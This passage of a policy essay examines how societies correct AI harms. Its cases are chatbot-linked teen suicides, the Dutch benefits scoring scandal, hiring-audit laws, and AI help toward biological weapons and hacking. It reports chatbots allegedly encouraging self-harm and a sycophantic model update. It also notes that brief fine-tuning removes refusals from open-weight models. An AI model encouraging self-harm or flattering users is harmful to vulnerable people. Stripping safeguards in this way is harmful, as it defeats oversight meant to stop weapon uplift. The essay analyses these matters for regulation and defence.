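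China also requires a provider to assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done this. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even if someone has been harmed, but the authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service.

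### Whether the changes reduced harm

No public evidence from 2026 shows that any of these changes has reduced suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's published results concern the model's replies. In October 2025, the company estimated that an updated GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm 65% less often than the August version. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations of this kind found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. These are large improvements, but OpenAI set the standards and measured the results itself, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Better replies may well prevent some deaths, but estimating how many would require comparing what later happened to similar users of the old and new versions.

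Recent lawsuits provide weak evidence that serious failures continued. In a complaint unredacted in October 2026, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI's chatbots were still encouraging self-harm in 2025, after Garcia had sued. Reuters cautions that the circumstances of those chats are unclear (*Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, The Straits Times). Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the behaviour (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*), but one journalist's informal test would probably miss a rare failure.

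Another suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had made its changes. His parents allege that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). Senate Bill 243 protects users in California and does not require operators to contact a parent. The family's claims are unproven, and one death cannot show whether such deaths have become more or less common.

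### How long correction took

The intervals below count calendar months from Setzer's death, the earlier of the two at the centre of the Garcia and Raine cases.

| Event | Date | Months since February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues; Character.AI has added a crisis pop-up | October 2024 | 8 |
| Adam Raine dies | April 2025 | 14 |
| OpenAI announces its 120-day plan | September 2025 | 19 |
| Senate Bill 243 takes effect | January 2026 | 23 |
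| China's rules take effect | July 2026 | 29 |
| First reports due in California | July 2027 | 41 |

The first product change therefore came within eight months and the first law within 23, or perhaps slightly sooner, since New York legislated on AI companions before California did. This was quick for legislation, given that persuasive evidence against DDT alone took decades. But it was slow compared with how fast companies could change their products, which was a matter of days, and Adam Raine died 14 months after Setzer while using a different company's chatbot. A correction at one firm does not protect another firm's customers unless the second firm learns from it or a rule requires it to act.

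These harms left society's means of correction intact, so courts could hear the families and legislators could respond, but no correction could help the people who had died. Kentucky's attorney general calls Character.AI's conduct an "uncontrolled experiment" on children. The phrase points to a moral problem with trial and error that the five conditions leave out, which is that the people who suffer from the errors may never have agreed to the trial.

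Chat logs made the harm unusually easy to trace because they record what the user and the chatbot wrote, and when. A family can use them to identify the product and the exact replies it objects to, which is far better evidence than most people harmed by a chemical have. The logs still cannot establish what a distressed teenager would have done without the chatbot, and the Garcia settlement left that question unanswered. They also help only if somebody reads them, and nobody knows how many harmful conversations have gone unexamined.

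The technical corrections were the easiest, because both companies hosted their models and could make changes for all users at once, such as replacing a model, adding a warning or excluding an age group.

### Whether tests before release would have caught the problem

Supporters of stricter testing can cite OpenAI's own account of the April update. The company's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged it and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company later admitted this was the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch. An outside examiner with the power to delay the release could have required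 a test for sycophancy.

In results from October 2025, OpenAI compared an earlier and an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide that it had written. The earlier version behaved as desired in 77% of them and the updated version in 91%. A company can run such a test before releasing a model, so OpenAI could have found much of the earlier version's weakness before releasing it.

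OpenAI was already testing answers to questions about suicide before its launches, but the alleged failures arose in long exchanges with vulnerable people, where each reply built on earlier ones. A small trial could even be misleading, because users tend to approve of a model that agrees with them. OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, so its testers were partly checking for the wrong uses. It later created a set of long test conversations based on real-world scenarios, which it could not ethically have obtained in advance by recruiting suicidal teenagers.

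This reply is convincing about the first failures but much less so about the later ones. From October 2024 at the latest, when Garcia made her allegations public, any developer could have tested each new model on simulated long conversations with a distressed minor. A year later, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. China's requirement to assess a service both before launch and as it grows is a sensible response, because the later assessments must cover how long people use the service, what they complain about and how the provider handled emergencies, which no one can know at launch.

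## Automated benefit and hiring decisions: harm that stays hidden

People who lose a benefit or are turned down for a job because of a score often never learn that there was a score, and they rarely have a record like the chatbot messages that families could read before they sued. These losses build up over years, and money or a review of the file can often repair at least part of them. On Barten's view, governments should therefore have time to find and correct them. The Dutch government took most of a decade to do so, and in American hiring nobody yet knows how much harm there is to correct.

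### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and works out the exact amount afterwards. In 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, began using a model to choose which applications to check. The model had learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated foreign citizenship as a risk factor, and the officials received no explanation of the scores. Parents could lose their payments during the review.

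The model was used to select parents for checks, but the law and the officials who applied it determined the consequences. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a family with a €12,000 bill and a €10,000 benefit would have to repay the entire €10,000 if it had receipts for only €1,500 of its own €2,000 share. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials could also refuse an affordable repayment plan to parents they decided had acted with intent or gross negligence.

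Staff also selected families without the model. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. So the total number of victims is a poor measure of the harm the model did. The usual estimate in early 2021 was 26,000 parents. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 people who had applied for compensation as victims, but nobody has established how many of them the model selected. Families selected by a fairer model would still have faced the same all-or-nothing rule.

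The Eindhoven families were among the first to get a hearing, partly because they shared an agency and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who could see that their cases were alike. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised their treatment and recommended compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly and should pay. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. By then journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had been pursuing the story for two years. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority stopped using the model that year, seven years after introducing it. In December a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, officials,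 parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

The government had already promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. Paying that sum was simpler than compensating the many parents who had also lost homes, jobs or businesses, because someone has to work out for each family which losses the tax authority caused and how much they are worth. Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensation in December 2024. In 2026, more than five years after the resignation, the government was still settling claims for these further losses.

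### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was meant to expose hidden discrimination by software that scores, ranks or selects people for a job or promotion. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the audit and notified candidates.

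An independent auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, or that it scores above the median. The auditor divides each group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get an "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance states that employers need not act on the result (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*).

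For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits in late 2023. The students checked a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, about as long as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the results and asked the employers to correct any mistakes. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

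These figures cannot show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has exempted itself or has no such tool.

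Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Withholding an unfavourable audit may well be cheaper than publishing it, because the audit can help an applicant sue, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

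Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Such software often includes automated screening. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose the example above had another 100 applicants who did not give their sex, and the tool advanced 30 of the 60 men and 10 of the 40 women among them. The true ratio would then be 0.71 instead of 0.8.

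A state audit published in December 2025 found at least 17 possible violations in 32 published bias audits where New York City officials had found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the state's auditors called its helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of their test calls never reached the right department. The department has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

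### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. He received only rejections, some within hours. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, and others have joined him in alleging that its screening tools disadvantage people by race, sex, age or disability. The plaintiffs rely on "disparate impact", the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even unintended ones. Workday denies the claims and says that its software considers only qualifications and that it tests its products for bias.

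After more than three years, the court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case in 2024. In May 2025 she let the plaintiffs notify other applicants who might have suffered age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people joined. In June 2026 she let most of the claims under California law go ahead, including claims by applicants from other states. The plaintiffs had argued that the scoring took place at Workday's California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

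The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue together. In September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify a class that could include millions of people. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked her to break up the age group, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The company argues that each customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that most customers never used one of the three disputed features. The judge plans a hearing in March. If Workday wins, the 15,000 could sue only individually, which few could afford to do over a single lost application.

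An audit under Local Law 144 would not have helped the age group, because the law requires figures only for sex and race.

### Why nobody could see the pattern

Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that few applicants have sued over AI screening, and that experts think many may not know employers use it. New York's helpline failures would have mattered less if people had known what to complain about. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the city had received no complaints under the law when the news service asked.

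Even an applicant who knows about the software cannot tell from one rejection whether it was unfair. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool advances 10% of younger applicants and 7% of equally qualified older ones. The impact ratio is 0.7, well below four-fifths. But a fair tool would probably have rejected any given older applicant too, so among 1,000 of them, nobody can identify the 30 who lost an interview because of their age. A small employer with 100 applicants in each group would see ten successes against seven, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each group, the gap is 300 people, far too large to attribute to chance. The pattern becomes visible only when somebody combines many decisions, which is why the argument over a joint lawsuit matters. Workday may be right that different settings make some of those decisions impossible to combine, but settling that requires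 data that only Workday and its customers have.

The Dutch parents faced the same difficulty with their own files. Each had a letter demanding money and a dispute about receipts, which looked like a private misfortune or mistake. The tax authority held the scores and the selection criteria. When some parents finally obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out large parts of them. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared unless someone had saved a copy. The city also has little independent knowledge of the AI tools its own agencies use. A state audit in August 2026 criticised it for relying on the agencies to report them, according to City & State (2026).

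Time alone therefore did not produce the feedback Barten's argument relies on. Both harms were survivable and the software was easy to change, but people could not notice the harm or trace its cause. The delay itself also did harm, since a family repaid after seven years may already have lost its home.

### The European Union's duties on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act is meant to produce the missing evidence before anyone is harmed. Its list of high-risk uses includes software for screening job applicants and systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Before selling such a system or putting it into service, the provider must assess its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. For hiring and benefits systems, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself.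 The duties start when a system goes on the market or into service, so the Act does not regulate most earlier research and development.

Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights before first using a high-risk system. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights. The organisation using it must keep the logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role.

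These duties would have helped a Dutch investigator considerably, but they are not yet in force. Lawmakers first planned to apply them to the listed uses from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply properly before the technical standards were ready. That concern is reasonable, but the delay also lets more systems escape the duties, because most systems already on the market when the rules start will have to comply only if their makers change the design significantly. Systems for public authorities must instead comply by a later deadline.

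### Can tests before use predict what happens in use?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, think regulators expect too much of tests before deployment. Engineers understand the physics of crashes well enough to predict that a car that survives one at 100 km/h will survive a slower one. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a large AI model reaches its answers. To show the problem, Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 language models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in details like wording and capital letters. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one model by as much as 20%. The researchers would therefore require human oversight for high-risk uses and audit what systems produce.

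The experiment is good evidence against certifying a chatbot on a single test score. It is weaker evidence about a model that scores benefit applications, because an examiner can run such a model on thousands of past cases. Finding the Dutch model's most obvious fault required no prediction, since anyone with its list of inputs could have seen that it used citizenship and asked why. But an examiner could not have learned from the model alone how officials would treat the people it selected, or that a €500 gap would cost a family €10,000. Human oversight, which Stanovsky and colleagues favour, did not solve the problem either. An official reviewed the applications the model selected, but without knowing the reasons for the score and under a rule that left little room for leniency.

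A related objection is that companies change their practices to avoid a rule. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) argues that laws such as the AI Act wrongly assume regulators can list risks in advance, when firms adapt and harm often arises from how people and systems interact. His data are on student dropout, so his argument about AI is largely by analogy. There is some direct support from New York, where one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. That may have helped applicants in New York, but it didn't help anyone else.

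Audits of real decisions can find harm that tests missed, provided the operator does not control whether anyone sees the audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central archive and a standard format for audits, which would keep bad results from disappearing from the record. Lawmakers could also attach consequences to those results. In Illinois, it has been a civil rights violation since January 2026 for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). That gives a bad audit legal weight, though it may also make employers more eager to avoid one.

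Such audits require logs, and the EU's minimum of six months looks too short. The Ombudsman's report came three years after benefits stopped in Eindhoven. An operator that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence long before anyone asked for it.

A right to an explanation would have helped the Dutch parents more than it would help most job applicants. A parent who learned that citizenship had raised her score would have had grounds for a complaint, but an applicant who learns that her skills scored 62 out of 100 still cannot tell whether the system generally scores people her age too low. Even so, the tax authority could have answered the parent's complaint by saying that the model only selected her file for checking and that an official had made the decision.

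## Help with biological weapons: why released weights cannot be recalled

A pandemic would be much harder to overlook than a biased score on a job application. For regulators, the problem with biological weapons is that the first visible harm could be a mass-casualty attack, which an AI developer may have made possible years earlier by releasing model weights it cannot recall.

Very few people can make a biological weapon. It takes scientific knowledge, practical skill, equipment and materials, and most people who might want to do it lack at least one of these. A model that supplied the knowledge and helped to solve problems along the way would increase the number who could. As an illustration, if one capable person in a million made an attempt each year, 10,000 capable people would produce one attempt a century on average, and 100,000 would produce one a decade. The concern here is a person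 who uses a model as a tool, so the threat does not depend on an AI system having aims of its own. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

Trial and error is a poor way to regulate this threat. A contagious disease can spread faster than authorities respond, and if the attacker ran a model on private hardware, investigators may never establish that a model helped. Liability adds little, because the damage could far exceed any developer's assets. Weil's proposal also depends on a near miss, and the first serious attempt might succeed without one.

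Experts disagree about how large the first attack could be. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a bioengineering researcher in War on the Rocks, rejects the idea that AI will invent a virus that destroys civilisation, and compares the near-term danger with natural pandemics and older weapons programmes. On that view, society would survive the first attack and could learn from it, but the harm would still be terrible if it took a pandemic to show that a model was too dangerous to publish.

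### What beginners managed in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks attempting five tasks that stood in for skilled work with viruses, with no one to teach them. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group of 76 who could use the internet but no AI, or a group of 77 who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety filters running.

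The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI help did (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person does not suggest that the models made anyone worse at the tasks, and it is only weak evidence that they do not help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

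Other results slightly favour the models. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped a little, but it may not have helped at all, and it is unlikely to have tripled the average beginner's chances.

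Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. One explanation is that people learn laboratory technique by watching and practising, which a chatbot cannot easily replace. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The trial's result may therefore not hold for newer models, which may make fewer mistakes, although beginners will still lack practical skill.

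AI made a much larger difference when novices worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

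### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic checks its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. This threshold mostly concerns how many people could carry out an attack. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons, which might be worse than any known today.

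Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the results of safety tests and came out with the models in September. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 as a precaution, because it finds it difficult to be fully confident either way. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2. Testers found that the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. None of the experts rated its help as equal to that of a world leader in the field.

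In its June card for the previous generation, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called the verdict on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For the September card, it had five biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the general microbiologists' plans, so the model already makes up for some missing expertise, at least in planning.

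Anthropic also decides where the thresholds lie. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the company reworded CB-2 in 2026. A model once had to "significantly help threat actors" to reach it, but now has to replace scarce experts, which is harder. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 even though it believed that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which would apparently have met the old wording. Policymakers should therefore not assume that a model below CB-2 would be of little use to a hostile state.

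### Why the trial and the thresholds are compatible

Hong and colleagues found little benefit from AI, but Anthropic restricts its models as if they could help someone commit mass murder. Both positions can be reasonable, partly because they concern different models. The trial began with models available in June 2025, more than a year before Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1. Abilities have also reached smaller models quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 could give unskilled attackers limited help, but it released the next version, Sonnet 5.5, with the protections for a CB-1 model, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

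The people and tasks differed too. The trial tested beginners on hands-on work, while most of Anthropic's evidence comes from written plans, expert ratings and tests on a computer. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which can hire people with laboratory skills, so the trial is almost irrelevant to it. Laboratory skill may also matter less as machines do more of the work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Sequitur Research's test of how much of a simulated laboratory project OpenAI's new model can carry out alone.

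The trial and Anthropic also use different standards of evidence. Researchers run a trial of this kind to find proof that AI helps, and this one found none on its main measure. Anthropic acts when it cannot rule out that AI helps enough to be dangerous, and the trial could not rule that out either. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The evidence does not show that AI has already made more people capable of an attack, but it does justify precautions that a company can later relax, and considerable caution about releases that it cannot take back.

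### Hosted models and published weights

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but filters check its conversations as they happen and block risky biology. Anthropic relaxes some of these filters in Mythos for vetted people and organisations. The company also pays outsiders to report ways round its safeguards, and it can act on those reports because every request passes through its servers.

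In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). There were five cases, and the users had hidden which countries they were in, according to War on the Rocks. These cases do not prove that anyone intended to build a weapon, and the users kept whatever they had already learned. But Anthropic could deny them further help. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company did so voluntarily. Another company might not have looked for such use.

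A hosted model's safeguards can also change from one week to the next. SecureBio regularly gives models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most results stayed flat for a month, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Such a change can make a model more useful to honest researchers, and a company could tighten a filter just as quickly. A regulator who tested the model only at launch would miss changes in either direction.

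A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all of these controls. It can remove the file from its own website but cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. Anyone with a copy can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can use it to remove those refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most several hundred steps of further training consistently defeat the existing protections. The likely reason is that safety training mostly hides knowledge the model still has.

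Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer has to judge correctly both what the model can do now and what people will do with it later, when they have better tools and prompts. The developer of a hosted model can correct a misjudgement after release. Open-weight models still trail the best hosted ones, so tests of hosted models give some warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. That warning is useful only before the weights are released.

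### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

If fine-tuning can uncover hidden knowledge, it is safer to keep the model from ever acquiring it. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from such a collection and trained new models on the rest.

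They filtered the documents in up to two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list and approved the more than 90% that had too few matches to be flagged. The flagged documents could then go to a small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which estimated whether each one contained the unwanted material. Because the classifier processed so few documents, it used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

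In the main phase of training, the researchers left out every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the total. In the final phase, which used a smaller collection, they compared two filters. One removed every flagged document, or 9.4% of the collection, and the other removed only those the classifier also rated harmful, or 5%. The word list alone therefore removed many documents that the classifier rated harmless, presumably including a lot of ordinary science.

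Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about related biology to avoid working with dangerous information. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

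The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models still knew much less than the unfiltered one, and they resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best protections added after initial training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those added protections, but it did not restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

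These results are promising, but they come from small models that performed worse than other open-weight models of the same size. The tests were multiple-choice questions, which cannot show whether a model could guide someone through a real project. The study also cannot establish whether a far more capable model could infer some of what the filter removed.

A determined attacker might also train for longer than the researchers, whose attempt took about 17 hours on two processors. They acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, since the harmless documents and questions they used cost their makers over $200,000, though nobody knows how much material a real attacker would need.

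Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions well when given the relevant passage, as might happen if they could search the web. A protection added after training helped with this weakness, but none of the defences withstood every combination of attacks. Filtering also seems to suit facts better than behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to avoid it.

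Developers have to filter material on biological weapons out of the training data before training, because nobody yet has a reliable way to make a model forget what it has learned. A developer that changes its mind later may have to retrain the model from the beginning. Barten distinguishes harms that governments can regulate at the point of use from an AI takeover, which they must prevent before development. This case does not obviously fit either category, because the danger comes from human attackers but the filtering has to happen before training.

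Filtering is nevertheless much milder than a moratorium. The developer can build as large a model as it likes and leave out only a small part of the data. A government could require filtering only of companies that intend to publish a model's weights, since other companies have further safeguards. A company that hosts a filtered model could give verified scientists access to the missing material through a separate database. The government would still have to decide what counts as hazardous, a question O'Brien, Casper and colleagues avoided by using an existing test.

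### The case for publishing weights

Publishing weights has considerable benefits. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists innovation, outside scrutiny of models, and less concentration of markets and decision-making power. Publishing weights also helps safety research. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers published their models so that others could study how filtering works. For the many models that add little to what an attacker could already do, these benefits easily justify release.

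Bernardi and colleagues also doubt that restrictions can keep a dangerous ability rare for long. Training GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of ability would therefore cover more developers each year, including smaller ones, and might eventually have to cover individuals. Removing knowledge of viruses from models can also hinder students and scientists who are trying to fight disease.

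The argument from falling costs is strong over ten years but much weaker over one or two. Withholding weights temporarily can give society time to prepare, and the developer can still publish them later. As with Arrow and Fisher's dam, waiting makes sense only if people use the time well.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest adapting, which means reducing the harm an AI capability does once it has spread. A society can make harmful use more difficult, limit the damage if someone attempts it, and help people recover. For biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and strengthen public health.

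### Screening DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks

Even with a model's help, an attacker still needs materials, and governments can regulate some of the companies that sell them. On 5 November 2026 the United States published a policy for scientists who use federal money to work with synthetic DNA. They must buy the DNA, and machines for making it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. These checks used to be voluntary. The requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*.

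Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. He was less sure that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must implement the policy, would get enough money to do so. The policy also leaves out people without federal funding, which a private attacker is unlikely to have. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close this gap and says the legal text already exists.

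American rules cannot bind a laboratory that orders from a supplier in another country. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt the same screening checks so they can sell to American customers. This could spread screening faster than a treaty would. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures.

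Public health measures reduce the damage if screening fails. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom *Science* also interviewed, considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both help against any pandemic, natural or deliberate, so the money is well spent even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated. Britain has already set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will also try to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

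Unlike rules for AI developers, defences of this kind work whichever model an attacker used, including one whose weights are already public. They are a good reason not to treat every open-weight release as a disaster, but they do not yet justify publishing a model that has reached CB-1. Screening is still incomplete, vaccines take time to make, and hospitals can help only after people have fallen ill. RAND recommends several layers of protection, from restricting access to models to preparing a response, because no single safeguard is reliable enough.

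A developer that publishes dangerous weights permanently removes one of those layers, possibly before the others are ready. The last American screening requirements will not take effect until October 2027, and anyone who downloads a model before then can keep using it indefinitely.

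## Models that can hack: control of release in 2026

Delaying the release of a model that can hack may be worthwhile even if another developer will soon publish an equally capable one, because engineers can usually repair software much faster than a country can vaccinate its population. Many attacks depend on a flaw in a program, and a model that can find the flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's maker. If the maker repairs the flaw first, the attacker gains less from getting the model later.

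Most cyberattacks are survivable, and companies have been learning from them for decades, but these attacks meet the other conditions for trial and error less reliably. A hospital knows when a gang has locked its files for ransom, but a spy may read a ministry's email for years without anyone noticing. Investigators who find an intruder may be unable to tell whether a model helped. One flaw in a popular program can expose millions of machines at once, and an attacker with a capable model may reach many of them before their owners respond.

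### Three release decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. It gave early access to people who defend software and networks, through a programme called Project Glasswing. A general release would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day. Glasswing gave a head start only to the defenders Anthropic admitted.

The American government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June and lifted them on 30 June. Export controls normally limit what a company may supply to other countries or to foreigners, and governments use them mostly for weapons and goods with military uses. They are an awkward way to control a model's release because they sort customers by location or origin, so they can cut off a hospital abroad without cutting off a criminal at home. These controls also lasted less than a month, which left little time for repairs.

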